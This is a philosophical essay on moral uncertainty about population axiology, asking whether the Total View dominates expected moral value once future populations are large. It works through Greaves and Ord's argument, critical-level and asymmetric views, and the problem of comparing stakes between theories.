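# Moral uncertainty about population axiology: does the Total View dominate expected value?

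## What do theories of population disagree about, and how can one choose while unsure?

A population axiology is a theory of which of two worlds is better when they may contain different people or different numbers of people. Many choices never raise this question because they barely change who will ever live. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves mentions some that do, including having another child, funding contraception, and stopping climate change from shrinking the population the Earth can support.

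The main theories disagree about the following choice. A generation of 10 billion people, each with a lifetime well-being of 50 on some scale, can prevent a catastrophe that would otherwise end humanity, but doing so would lower each person's well-being by one unit. If they prevent it, another 100 billion people will live later at a level of 40, which is still a good life. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) discusses similar choices about extinction and settling other planets. In a realistic case, the sacrifice would only make the large future more likely. To keep the arithmetic short, we assume that the protection is certain to work and that extinction is certain without it, and we don't count people who have already died.

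### The theories and their formulas

On the Total View, or totalism, the value of a world is the sum of everyone's well-being, V = a × n, where n is the number of people who ever live and a is their average lifetime well-being. A life is worth living if its well-being is above zero. On the Average View, the value of a world is just the average, V = a. The two views rank worlds identically when n is fixed, so one cannot use fixed-population cases to choose between them.

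Variable value views fall between the Total View and the Average View. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, started from the idea that extra people matter more when there are few people than when there are many. One of Hurka's formulas, Variable Value I, is V = a × g(n), where g rises with population size at a decreasing rate and never passes a ceiling. Variable Value II is V = f(a) × g(n), where f also rises at a decreasing rate, so that improving the average counts for less when it is already high. Variable Value I is close to the Total View in small populations, where g is nearly a straight line, and close to the Average View in huge ones, where g is nearly flat.

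Person-affecting views restrict whose well-being counts. Jan Narveson wrote that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people", and two theories try to make this idea precise. Presentism counts only people who exist now or have existed. Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever one chooses, which can include people not yet conceived. Both add up the well-being of the people they count.

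Critical-level views subtract a fixed amount α from the welfare of each life before adding: V = (a − α) × n. The Total View is the case where α is zero. Defenders of other critical-level views, including John Broome, generally want α above zero, so that a life can be worth living for the person who has it and still make the world slightly worse.

Applied to the opening choice, with n in billions, the formulas give this:

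| Theory | Value of a world | Without the sacrifice | With the sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total View | a × n | 500 | 4,490 |
| Average View | a | 50 | 40.8 |
| Variable Value I, with g(n) = n/(n + 1) | a × g(n) | 45.5 | 40.5 |
| Variable Value II, same g, f(a) = √a | f(a) × g(n) | 6.43 | 6.33 |
| Presentism | a × n, past and present people only | 500 | 490 |
| Necessitarianism | a × n, people who exist either way only | 500 | 490 |
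| Critical level, α = 10 | (a − α) × n | 400 | 3,390 |
| Critical level, α = 45 | (a − α) × n | 50 | −460 |

So far, only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Some of the verdicts also depend on the parameters chosen. If g flattens more slowly, say as n/(n + 10), the sacrifice scores higher under Variable Value I, 37.4 to 25. The critical-level verdict reverses when α passes 39.9. So a person could be sure which family of theories is right and still not know the answer, because nobody has a good way to set the parameter.

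The Average View's verdict depends on leaving the dead out of the average. Greaves and Ord point out that living standards have risen over the centuries, so further generations at today's level would raise the all-time average. If the dead are counted, the Average View might well favour survival. When theories agree in this way, one can act without settling which is right, but they disagree about many choices.

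### What each theory costs

The best-known objection to the Total View is Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, from 1984. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and 26 others, 2021) quotes the original formulation. For any world in which ten billion people or more all live very well, one can imagine a far bigger population that would be better, other things equal, although everyone in it has a life "barely worth living". For example, ten billion people at level 100 have a total wellbeing of one trillion, and two trillion people at level 1 have twice that.

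The Average View avoids this but has an arguably worse implication. Suppose ten people live at level 50. Adding one person at −10, a life of net suffering, lowers the average to about 44.5. Adding ten people at 30, all with good lives, lowers it to 40. The Average View therefore ranks adding the one miserable person above adding the ten people with good lives, which philosophers call the Sadistic Conclusion.

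Hurka's views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion because g has a ceiling. However many barely-worth-living lives there are, their value cannot exceed that ceiling times a tiny number. But Variable Value I also implies the Sadistic Conclusion. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga prove that, given a mild condition on what happens in the limit, a large class of variable value views imply the Sadistic Conclusion if they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

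A positive critical level has the same problem, since adding enough decent lives just under α counts as worse than adding a few lives of suffering. It also implies a version of Parfit's result, in which a vast population with lives barely above α is better than any population with excellent lives. Raising α makes this result easier to accept but makes the sadistic implication harder to accept.

The person-affecting views have different problems. If everyone affected is yet to be conceived, presentism ranks a future of bliss and a future of torment as equally good. Under necessitarianism, an irrelevant option can change the ranking of the others. In Greaves's example, one person exists in all three available outcomes and another exists in only the first two. The second person's welfare doesn't count in comparing those two outcomes while the third is available, but it would count if the third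 were removed.

Parfit hoped for a theory that would avoid all of these problems, but several philosophers have since proved impossibility theorems, each showing that no population axiology can satisfy every condition on some short list of very plausible ones. People reasonably differ over which condition to give up, so Greaves and Ord think any honest inquirer will end up uncertain.

### Acting without knowing which theory is true

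An uncertain person still has to choose, since doing nothing about extinction is also a choice. Greaves and Ord use the term "effective axiology" for the ranking that such a person should act on. They consider four accounts of what it is.

Perhaps the true axiology should guide the choice, whether or not anyone can tell which one it is. Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden defend versions of this view for morality in general, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* sets out their reasons. Harman argues that if what people ought to do depended on their moral beliefs, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, which Harman denies. Weatherson finds something fetishistic in wanting to do the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, instead of caring about what makes it right.

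An obvious objection is that this doesn't help the person who has to decide. In a case from Frank Jackson, a doctor must choose between three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will relieve it without curing it. Of the other two, one is a perfect cure and the other is fatal, but she can't tell which is which. Clearly she should prescribe the partial remedy, though she is certain that it isn't the best drug. Weatherson and the others can agree, because her ignorance is medical, but they deny that moral ignorance works the same way. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) reply that people are unsure about many kinds of propositions, biological and mathematical, necessary and contingent, without needing a new decision rule for each. Making an exception for moral propositions looks arbitrary. This argument is less a refutation than a fair reason to put the burden of proof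 on those who make the exception.

Another account says that the effective axiology is the one the person believes outright. This offers no guidance to someone torn between five theories, because they believe none of them outright.

Another option, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory in which you have the most credence, meaning your degree of confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Many people who call themselves Kantians or utilitarians seem to do roughly this. Greaves and Ord raise three objections to it.

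- With many theories in play, the favourite may command only 10 percent credence. The rule can then pick an option that the person is 90 percent sure is much worse than an available alternative.
- It gives no reason to find out what the other theories imply, even those with almost as much credence, so broad support for an option counts for nothing.
- It needs a privileged way of counting theories, and there probably isn't one. Suppose someone has 60 percent credence in critical-level views and 40 percent in the Average View. If they notice that their 60 percent covers two different critical levels, at 30 percent each, the Average View becomes the favourite, though their confidence in it has not moved.

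Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the rule in 2014, answered the counting problem by treating two theories as one only if you are certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues object that any real person's favourite theory would then have only a tiny credence. In their example, someone has 2 percent credence in utilitarianism and 1 percent in each of 98 variants of prioritarianism, the view that benefits to the worse off matter more. All 98 variants favour one option, but the rule picks the other because utilitarianism favours it. Choosing the option most likely to be right, a rule called My Favourite Option, solves the counting problem but, like My Favourite Theory, ignores how much is at stake.

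The remaining account does take stakes into the reckoning. It ranks options by expected moral value (EMV), which is the average of the values that the rival theories give an option, weighted by credence:

EMV(A) = p₁V₁(A) + p₂V₂(A) + …

Here p₁ is the person's credence in one theory, V₁(A) is the value of option A on that theory, and so on for the other theories. Greaves and Ord defend this approach partly by analogy with ordinary risk. Nobody should take a coin flip that pays £10 on heads and costs £1,000 on tails, even though winning is as likely as losing. People lock their bicycles even when they think theft is less than 5 percent likely.

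Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, gives a case that shows the same thing with moral theories. We can add credences of 60 and 40 percent to his numbers. A bold option is worth 5 on the more credible theory and 1 on the less credible one, while a cautious option is worth 4 on both. The bold option's EMV is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4, against 4 for the cautious one. The less credible theory determines the ranking because the options differ by three units on that theory and by only one on its rival. The bold option would have the higher EMV only if credence in the favoured theory were above 75 percent.

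The calculation assumes that a unit on one theory is comparable with a unit on another, and a defender of My Favourite Theory can deny this. So Gustafsson, by now a former defender, built an argument from the same payoffs that needs no such comparison. Someone is evenly split between two theories and expects to read a new argument that will raise one of them to 60 percent, without knowing which. Whichever theory gains, they will then face a choice where the bold option is worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and the cautious option is worth 4 on both. My Favourite Theory recommends boldness either way. If one of the two theories is true, there is a 60 percent chance that the new argument will favour it, so on that theory always being bold has an expected value of 3.4, while always being cautious has 4. The same holds for the other theory. My Favourite Theory therefore leads to a plan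 that is worse in expectation on every theory the person takes seriously. This objection looks more damaging than the three complaints because it grants My Favourite Theory its main selling point, that it needs no comparisons between theories.

Greaves and Ord, like Gustafsson, use the phrase "expected moral value". Later work, including *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (MacAskill and Ord 2018), mostly uses "expected choiceworthiness", meaning the expected strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The difference matters a little, because Greaves and Ord's claim is about which outcomes are better, not what anyone must do. Someone who thinks that rights or promises limit the pursuit of the good could accept their whole argument and still refuse to impose the sacrifice on an unwilling generation.

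Greaves and Ord also narrow their claim by setting aside views on which worlds with different populations are often incomparable, such as those of David Heyd and Ralf Bader, because a weighted average needs a number from every theory. They admit that this is a serious restriction and say they have very little idea how to handle the general case.

Among the theories that do assign numerical values, the stakes can be very unequal. In the opening choice, the options differ by 10 units under presentism and by 3,990 under the Total View, if a unit of a living person's well-being counts the same under both theories. That gap widens with every person added to the future.

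## Why does the Total View take over as the numbers grow?

Suppose the future in the opening choice holds n billion people at level 40. On the Total View, the sacrifice is better by 40n − 10. Under presentism and necessitarianism, it is worse by 10, whatever n is. On the Average View, it is worse by less than 10, because the average starts at 50 and stays above 40. Variable value views have a ceiling, which also limits the loss, and with the formulas used earlier it stays below 6.

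Now give the Total View a credence of p and divide the rest among these rivals in any way. If all the numbers are on one scale, the rivals can pull down the EMV of the sacrifice by at most 10(1 − p). The sacrifice is therefore sure to have the higher EMV when

p(40n − 10) > 10(1 − p), which simplifies to n > 1/(4p).

At 1 percent credence in the Total View, any number of future people above 25 billion is enough for the view to dominate expected value. At a credence of one in a million, the threshold is 250 trillion. There is such a threshold for every credence above zero.

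The general argument holds the credences fixed and lets the population grow. If the difference between two options grows without limit on one theory, and stays under some fixed cap on every theory that ranks them the other way, the uncapped theory eventually determines the EMV ranking. Greaves and Ord call this overpowering. The proof requires the theories to be comparable at some exchange rate that doesn't change with population size, but it works for any such rate. If a unit on the rival theories counted for a thousand units on the Total View, the cap would rise from 10 to 10,000, and a larger future population would still exceed it. The rate does matter a great deal to whether real populations are large enough.

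### Adding one person

In the simplest of Greaves and Ord's three scenarios, N people have an average welfare of 50, and we can add one person at 10 without affecting anyone else. On the Total View this is an improvement of 10, so the stakes don't grow with N. The new average is (50N + 10)/(N + 1), which is 50 − 40/(N + 1), so on the Average View the addition is worse by 40/(N + 1).

Take someone with 1 percent credence in the Total View and 99 percent in the Average View, and use the same numerical units for both. The EMV of adding the person, minus the EMV of not adding them, is

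0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 40/(N + 1) = 0.1 − 39.6/(N + 1).

This is positive once N + 1 exceeds 396.

| People already there | Fall in the average | EMV difference |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | −3.86 |
| 99 | 0.4 | −0.296 |
| 395 | 0.101 | 0 |
| 9,999 | 0.004 | +0.096 |

The Total View dominates here because the stakes on the opposing views shrink to zero. Presentism and necessitarianism have no influence at any population size, since no one whose welfare counts under those views is better or worse off. A theory with nothing at stake doesn't affect how options rank in expected value, however credible it is. For example, someone who is 99.9 percent sure that all options are equally good, and splits the remaining 0.1 percent evenly between two other theories, should rank options exactly as if they had 50 percent credence in each of those two.

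This result reverses the intuition behind variable value views. Hurka thought that adding a person of below-average well-being could improve a small population but make a large one worse. Under Variable Value I with g(n) = 1,000n/(n + 1,000), for example, adding the person at 10 is good if there are fewer than 250 people and bad if there are more. EMV does the opposite, as Greaves and Ord note. It rejects the addition when the population is small and favours it when the population is large, though someone torn between the Total View and the Average View might expect a compromise like Variable Value I.

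They also write that once EMV agrees with the Total View, it continues to agree as the population grows. This is true for a mixture of the Total View and the Average View, but not in general. With 1 percent credence in the Total View and 99 percent in the variable value view just described, EMV favours the addition up to 253 people, opposes it from 254 to about 394,000, and favours it again after that. This counterexample doesn't affect the limit result.

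### Extinction and space settlement

In the extinction scenario, the present generation can make itself slightly better off at a small risk that nobody will live after it. This time the size of the possible future population goes to infinity. On the Total View, the expected loss from the risky option is the probability of extinction times the number of future people times their average well-being, so it grows without limit as the population does. Under the person-affecting views, the gain from the risky option is a fixed benefit to a fixed number of people.

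If the sacrifice in the opening choice is less likely to work, the Total View still takes over, but only with a larger future population. If the sacrifice bought only a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival, a person with 1 percent credence in the Total View would need a future of more than 25 trillion people, instead of 25 billion, to be sure of favouring it. Greaves and Ord assume that future people are better off than present ones, so in their version the Average View also favours safety. In the opening choice it opposes the sacrifice, but this makes no difference once the population is large enough, because averages are capped in both cases.

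In the settlement scenario, people alive at some future time can give up some well-being to send missions to other planets. Greaves and Ord assume that everyone who would later live on Earth is unaffected, and let the number of settlements go to infinity. Suppose 10 billion people give up one unit each, life on Earth is otherwise at 50, and each settlement holds a billion people at level 5. With n settlements, and counting in billions as before, settling is better by 5n − 10 on the Total View. The average can't fall by more than 45, however many settlers there are. With 1 percent credence in the Total View and the rest in the Average View, about 900 settlements are enough to give settling the higher expected value. The argument works even if the settlers' lives are much worse than lives on Earth, as long as their well-being is above zero.

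In the two large-scale scenarios, unlike the case of one added person, the stakes on the Total View grow while the opposing stakes stay capped. The EMV advantage of survival or settlement therefore grows without limit, so it can make up for a small probability or an extra loss. In the one-person case the advantage never exceeds 0.1, although Greaves and Ord make the same claim about all three scenarios. Suppose that adding the person makes the existing population worse off by 0.2 units in total, and that someone has 1 percent credence in the Total View and 99 percent in presentism. The addition gains 0.01 × 9.8 = 0.098 and loses 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198, so they should refuse it, however large the population is. Adding a person usually involves some loss to others, so the one-person result is the most fragile of the three.

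### The effective critical level

Strictly speaking, the winner is usually some other critical-level view. On every critical-level view, an extra person at a given level has the same value however many people there are, so none of these views is capped. Greaves and Ord state without proof that credences in several of them act like credence in one. The proof is short. Let W be the sum of everyone's well-being and n the number of people, and take someone with 40 percent credence in the Total View and 10 percent in a view with critical level α. Together these contribute

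0.4W + 0.1(W − αn) = 0.5W − 0.1αn = 0.5(W − (α/5)n).

That equals the contribution of a 50 percent credence in a single view with critical level α/5. In general, the effective critical level is the average of the views' critical levels, weighted by credence. The derivation assumes that a unit of well-being has the same value on all these views, which is natural because they disagree only about what to subtract.

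If α is 20, the effective level in this example is 4, and a future at level 40 is far above it. But if the credences are swapped, with 10 percent in the Total View and 40 percent in a critical level of 20, the effective level becomes 16, so each extra person at level 10 counts as −6. The more such people there are, the more negative the EMV of creating them becomes, even though each one is an improvement according to the Total View.

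So a nonzero credence in the Total View eventually decides the ranking only if the new people live above the effective critical level. Someone with 1 percent credence in the Total View needs just over 4 percent credence in a critical level of 50 to push the effective level above 40, and a large enough future at level 40 then counts against the sacrifice. Greaves and Ord expect future people to live above any reasonable weighted average, so they doubt that the refinement changes much in practice. That expectation may well be right, but it is a guess about how good future lives will be, and the limit argument does not support it.

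William MacAskill relied on this result in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which argues that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority. In a review of the book, Plant (2023) notes that MacAskill's views on moral uncertainty lead to a critical-level view with a "low but positive critical level". Plant treats this as practically the same as the Total View, but adds that higher levels would progressively weaken MacAskill's case, assuming that future people will generally have good lives.

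What We Owe The Future's *End Notes* cite Greaves and Ord here, along with a result by Teruji Thomas and Christian Tarsney that other population theories converge in practice on the critical-level view. The Average View illustrates this. Adding m people at level w to N people at level 50 changes the average by m(w − 50)/(N + m). When N is much larger than m, this is close to m(w − 50)/N, which is the critical-level formula with a level of 50, divided by N. So the Average View ranks small additions to a large population as a demanding critical-level view would. The Total View outweighs it only because dividing by N shrinks the Average View's stakes as the population grows.

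### Views that give suffering more weight

Greaves and Ord don't claim to have ruled out every possible rival. They say a theory would avoid being overpowered in the extinction case only if it ranked the risky option higher by an amount that grows without limit as the future population grows. The "Reverse Total View", on which the value of a world is minus the sum of everyone's well-being, meets this condition but is completely implausible. They doubt that any serious theory they missed would meet it.

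Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, argued that a well-known family of theories does meet it. Many people think it is bad to create a miserable life but not good, or not equally good, to create a happy one. Rozendal calls theories that build on this intuition asymmetric views. Let H be the total happiness in a future and S the total suffering, both written as positive numbers. The Total View gives the future a value of H − S, and an asymmetric view gives it rH − S, where r is less than 1. Strict versions set r to zero, so only suffering counts, while moderate versions give happiness some weight, but less than the same amount of suffering.

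In one of Rozendal's examples, a future contains 10²¹ lives at +1,000 and half as many at −1,000. This future is worth 5 × 10²³ on the Total View and −4 × 10²³ on a moderate view with r = 1/10. Doubling the population doubles both values, so neither grows faster than the other.

What this does to the takeover is easiest to see with a strict view. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in the Total View, 0.6 in a view that counts only suffering, and 0.2 in capped theories, which stop mattering as the future grows. If the first two share a unit, the EMV of a very large future is approximately

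0.2(H − S) − 0.6S = 0.2H − 0.8S.

This person should favour the larger future only if its happiness is more than four times its suffering. Whatever the population size, the ratio of happiness to suffering must exceed 1 plus the credence in the suffering-only view divided by the credence in the Total View. If the credence in the Total View were 0.01 instead of 0.2, happiness would have to be more than 61 times as great as suffering. Against this kind of rival, a larger population doesn't make up for a small credence in the Total View. The exchange rate also matters at any population size, since doubling the weight of a unit on the suffering-only view raises the required ratio from four to seven.

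The verdict also depends on what counts as suffering. Rozendal distinguishes asymmetric views that compare whole lives from those that compare moments within lives. Imagine a future in which every life contains 60 units of happiness and 20 of suffering. If suffering counts only when a life is bad overall, none of it counts here, and each life contributes 0.2 × 40 = 8 to EMV. If every moment of suffering counts, each life contributes 0.2 × 40 − 0.6 × 20 = −4. So a person with the same credences should want this future to be as large as possible on the first view and prefer extinction on the second.

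Strict asymmetric views matter under EMV even if most people find them implausible, because EMV weights every theory by credence. These views imply that extinction would be better than any future with some suffering in it, however good it was otherwise. Rozendal thinks this discredits them for most people, and concentrates on the moderate versions. But Greaves and Ord's argument is interesting precisely because a theory most people find repugnant can still decide the ranking. It would be odd to count the Total View at 1 percent credence but exclude a suffering-only view at the same credence. A defender of the takeover would do better to argue from the exact credences. If someone gives the Total View 20 times as much credence as the suffering-only view, a future needs only slightly more happiness than suffering for EMV to rank it above extinction.

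Prioritarianism may be another exception. Greaves and Ord say that their results carry over to prioritarian theories, which they construct by using a different kind of average in the formulas. Their examples use logarithms and square roots, neither of which is defined for lives with welfare below zero. Rozendal suggests that these lives are the problem, because a prioritarian theory could give more and more weight to preventing misery as the population grows, and its stakes might then grow as fast as the Total View's or faster.

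### Theories that the proof leaves out

This argument applies to theories that can go into a weighted average. Greaves and Ord leave out theories that rank worlds without any measure of how much better one is than another, though they think this excludes none of the main contenders. They also leave out actualist theories, on which the value of a world depends on which world is actual, but expect that including them would complicate the analysis without changing the result. Cyclic theories, on which A can be better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, are harder to accommodate. Incomplete theories, on which some worlds are neither better than, worse than, nor as good as others, are also harder to accommodate.

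Critical-range views illustrate incompleteness and are closely related to the views that prevail in the limit argument. Thornley, in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, explains them with a choice between one person at level 5 and three people at level 2. On the Total View the three people are better, by 6 to 5. With a critical level of 4 the one person is better, by 1 to −6. A critical-range view uses a range of levels, say from 0 to 4, and counts one population as at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high at every level in the range. The populations in this example are incommensurable because their ranking at 0 is the reverse of their ranking at 4. John Broome reads the range as indeterminacy about where the critical level lies, while Mozaffar Qizilbash and Wlodek Rabinowicz hold that such populations are "on a par".

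On these views, larger numbers can make it harder to rank two options. With a critical range from 0 to 4, n extra people at level 3 are worth anything from +3n to −n, and the spread widens as n grows. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* presses the objection that, on critical-range views, lives with nothing good or bad in them can neutralize goodness and badness elsewhere. For example, a benefit of 10 to existing people is no longer an improvement if it comes with creating three people at level 0, because the combination is worth +10 at one end of the range and −2 at the other.

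One could try to extend the EMV approach by calculating separately for each level in the range. Someone with 10 percent credence in the Total View and 40 percent in this critical-range view would then have an effective range from 0 to 3.2. A large future at level 40 is above that range, so the verdict in favour of survival stands. A large future at level 3 falls inside it, so the person gets no ranking, however many people would live. This extension fits Broome's reading best, because on that reading each level is a candidate for the true one. It is less clear what the extension would mean if the populations really are on a par. What We Owe The Future doesn't address the problem either, because MacAskill assumes, to keep the discussion manageable, that any two populations can be ranked.

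## Does the result depend on how stakes are compared between theories?

The Total View takes over eventually at any fixed exchange rate between its units and those of its rivals, but the rate determines how many people that takes. Greaves and Ord illustrate the difficulty with two small populations. Population A has 4 people at level 50, for a total of 200, and population B has 16 people at level 25, for a total of 400. Someone with equal credence in the Total View and the Average View might calculate the EMV of B minus the EMV of A as

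½ × (400 − 200) + ½ × (25 − 50) = 87.5,

and so prefer B. But the Average View would rank all worlds in the same order if we multiplied its values by a million, making A worth 50 million and B worth 25 million. The calculation would then favour A by almost 12.5 million. Any multiplier above eight reverses the ranking.

Multiplying the values also preserves the ratios between value differences, and nothing else in the Average View seems to give a reason to choose one multiplier over another. Comparing a value difference on one theory with a value difference on another (an intertheoretic comparison) therefore needs some further basis.

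### Can two theories share a unit?

Sceptics such as James Hudson, Edward Gracely and John Broome think that comparisons of stakes between theories are always, or almost always, impossible. Brian Hedden argues that the obvious comparison, which counts a unit of average happiness the same as a unit of total happiness, leads to absurd results. EMV would then favour a policy that raised the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness, unless one's credence in the Total View was below about 1 in 12 billion.

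MacAskill and colleagues reply that nobody would reason this way about an empirical hypothesis. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, this possibility would have dominated any estimate of the test's expected value, but that was no reason to think that losing the planet would be less bad if Teller was right. This is a good answer to the complaint that one theory swamps another, but it doesn't justify Hedden's one-to-one rate. Everyone could agree that losing the planet was far worse than cancelling a test, whereas people disagree about how large the stakes are on the Total View relative to the Average View.

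One reply to the sceptics, the content-based approach, is to look for something that both theories value equally. Presentism and the Total View seem to agree about what a unit of well-being is worth to a person who already exists, and disagree only about whether future people count too. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, defends the approach with the case of someone who is sure that pleasure is valuable but unsure about beauty. One theory values only pleasure, and the other values both and fixes how much beauty is worth a unit of pleasure. Pleasure then provides the common unit. Tarsney admits that this can fail if the person's credence in the two theories depends on different views about the nature of value. He argues only that some comparisons are possible, which is enough to show that the sceptics' objection doesn't hold in every case.

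Structural approaches normalize theories, which means rescaling their values to have the same spread, regardless of what is valuable on each theory. Range normalization, which Ted Lockhart proposed in 2000, makes the gap between the best and worst options the same on every theory. Variance normalization instead equalizes the average squared distance of the options' values from their mean.

On the universal-scale approach, moral theories already measure value on one scale. There are then many Average Views, which rank worlds identically but differ in how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues defend this idea with the example of a woman who values her family's welfare above strangers' and then comes to value everyone's equally. She could do this by valuing her family's welfare less or strangers' welfare more. Both changes lead to the same ranking of options, but more is at stake after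 the second.

An uncertain person has to divide their credence among such versions, and the division can change the result. Suppose that, in the choice between A and B, the 50 percent credence in the Average View consists of 45 percent in the ordinary version and 5 percent in a version with a hundred times the stakes. Together they contribute (0.45 + 0.05 × 100) × (−25) = −136.25, against +100 from the Total View, so A has the higher expected value. Gustafsson objects that the usual arguments for a moral theory support all its versions equally, so any division of credence among them is arbitrary. MacAskill and colleagues answer that some versions are clearly less plausible than others, such as one that makes an ordinary year of healthy life a million times more valuable than utilitarianism does. That may exclude the extremes, but it leaves a wide range, and in this example any multiplier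 above 71 changes the answer.

Subjectivists accept some arbitrariness. They think everyone must settle on some exchange rates between theories, but that many different rates are rationally permissible, just as some philosophers of probability think that many starting credences are permissible. Subjectivists can draw on a theorem by Stefan Riedener, which shows that if someone's overall judgements under moral uncertainty satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and a plausible dominance condition, one can represent those judgements as maximizing expected value at definite exchange rates. But as Gustafsson points out, many conflicting sets of judgements satisfy these conditions.

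Riedener later proposed a constructivist account, on which comparisons between theories result from an ideal deliberation, guided by epistemic norms, about what one ought to do in light of one's uncertainty. On this view, the comparisons are not facts that hold independently of uncertain people. This avoids the need for a universal scale, but it also seems to reduce the role of EMV, since one must partly settle how to act before there are any exchange rates to use in the calculation.

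### What the stakes come to with a shared unit

Greaves and Ord use the content-based approach to estimate whether real populations are large enough. They consider someone who divides their credence between the Total View and a person-affecting view, and assume that both views assign the same value to benefits to existing people.

In their extinction example, humanity has an expected future of one million years, or 10,000 centuries. With 7 billion people per century, each living for a hundred years, that makes 70 trillion future people. The present generation can cut the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000, which saves 700 million lives in expectation. To do this, 7 billion people each give up 0.1 percent of their lifetime well-being, which is equivalent to 7 million whole lives. The sacrifice is better by 700 − 7 = 693 million lives on the Total View and worse by 7 million on the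 person-affecting view. The stakes are therefore 99 times higher on the Total View, so the sacrifice has the higher expected value if credence in that view is above 1 percent.

The figure of 7 billion makes no difference, because it applies to every generation and cancels out. The ratio is

(future generations × cut in risk) ÷ (share of well-being given up) − 1 = (10,000 × 0.00001) ÷ 0.001 − 1 = 99.

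If one of these three inputs were ten times less favourable, the ratio would fall to 9, and the Total View would need more than 10 percent credence. If one were a hundred times less favourable, the ratio would fall to zero, and even on the Total View, making the sacrifice would be no better or worse than not making it.

Greaves and Ord consider a million years a very conservative estimate. Mammalian species last one to two million years on average, and the Earth should remain habitable for over a billion. The figure is an average over possible futures, so a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years would alone contribute 10 million years. But a steady extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per year would give an expected future of only 10,000 years, the length at which the Total View becomes indifferent. The estimate therefore depends on humanity having a reasonable chance of reaching a long period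 of very low risk. The cost and the reduction in risk are for a hypothetical policy, so a real policy would need its own estimates.

The settlement example has much larger stakes. People alive at the time accept a 10 percent lower quality of life for a century, which starts a cascade of settlements that reaches 100,000 planets. Each settlement lasts 200,000 years, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. An Earth-century is the well-being of Earth's population over a hundred years. Each settlement is worth 2,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 100 Earth-centuries, and all 100,000 are worth 10 million. The initial sacrifice is 0.1 Earth-centuries. The stakes are therefore about 100 million to 1, and a credence in the Total View of just over 1 in 100 million is enough to favor settlement.

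Most of this ratio comes from the number of planets and the lifetime of the settlements. Greaves and Ord say that the Total View would still prevail, at any remotely reasonable credences, with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each. This is slightly overstated. The settlements would then be worth 5 Earth-centuries and the stakes would be 49 to 1, so the Total View would need more than 2 percent credence to prevail. Elsewhere, they suggest 1 percent as a reasonable minimum for the Total View and its critical-level relatives. The calculation also assumes that the attempt is certain to work. With the original inputs but a one-in-a-million chance of success, the ratio falls to 99 to 1, as in the extinction example.

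### How the choice of unit can undo this

In the extinction example, we have 30 percent credence in the Total View and 70 percent in the person-affecting view. With the shared unit, the sacrifice gains 0.3 × 99 = 29.7 and loses 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so it wins easily. Range normalization over the two options gives each theory's better option a value of 1 and its worse option a value of 0. The sacrifice then scores 0.3 and doing nothing scores 0.7, so doing nothing wins. Under this normalization, the sacrifice wins only if credence in the Total View is above 50 percent, however many future people there are.

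Greaves and Ord concede that "all bets are off" on structural approaches. They say that a theory with low credence can still prevail on some of them, but omit the details. This can happen, for example, when we add an option such as a wasteful programme that would provide the same protection at a hundred times the cost.

| Option | Total View | Person-affecting view | Total View, normalized | Person-affecting view, normalized | EMV at 30 and 70 percent |
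|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Sacrifice | 99 | −1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.993 |
| Wasteful programme | 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The wasteful programme makes the sacrifice look small on the person-affecting view, so about 1 percent credence in the Total View is again enough for it to prevail. Neither theory gives any reason to choose the wasteful programme, but its availability reverses the ranking of the other two options. That is hard to accept if the normalized numbers are meant to measure how much is really at stake.

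Content-based comparisons can also undo the result when the rival is the Average View. Greaves and Ord don't work through the following calculation, which uses the earlier case of adding one person at level 10 to N people at level 50. Giving one unit of well-being to one existing person raises the total by 1 and the average by 1/N. For the two views to agree on the value of this benefit, we have to multiply the Average View's values by N. The Average View's loss from adding the person then changes from 40/(N + 1), which vanishes as N grows, to 40N/(N + 1), which approaches 40. The gain on the Total View is still 10, so the credence needed in the Total View approaches 80 percent in large populations.

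Greaves and Ord rule this out by requiring a fixed exchange rate, but that condition doesn't determine which rate to use. Someone could match the two views at a population of 10 billion and then keep that rate. With 1 percent credence in the Total View and the rest in the Average View, they should add the person only if there are already about 4 trillion people, whereas in the original calculation the threshold was only 396.

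Tarsney reports a general version of this problem. Andrew Sepielli had suggested matching two theories on a set of options where they agree about the ratios of value differences. He gave up the proposal after MacAskill pointed out that there may be several such sets, which give conflicting exchange rates. The Average View and the Total View are a clear example. They agree about these ratios among all worlds with the same population size, so they can be matched at any population size.

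In the opening choice, the sacrifice lowers the average by 9.18 and raises the total by 3,990 billion. For someone who divides their credence between these two views, the credence needed in the Total View depends on where they match them:

| Population size at which the views agree | Credence the Total View needs |
|---|---|
| 1 person | About 1 in 430 billion |
| 10 billion people, as without the sacrifice | 2.2 percent |
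| 110 billion people, as with the sacrifice | 20.2 percent |
| 10¹⁰⁰ people | Almost 100 percent |

MacAskill and colleagues use the one-person world and the world of 10¹⁰⁰ people to show that either view can be made to dominate. The two middle rows are more troubling, because both populations are possible outcomes of the same choice and neither is obviously the better place to match the views.

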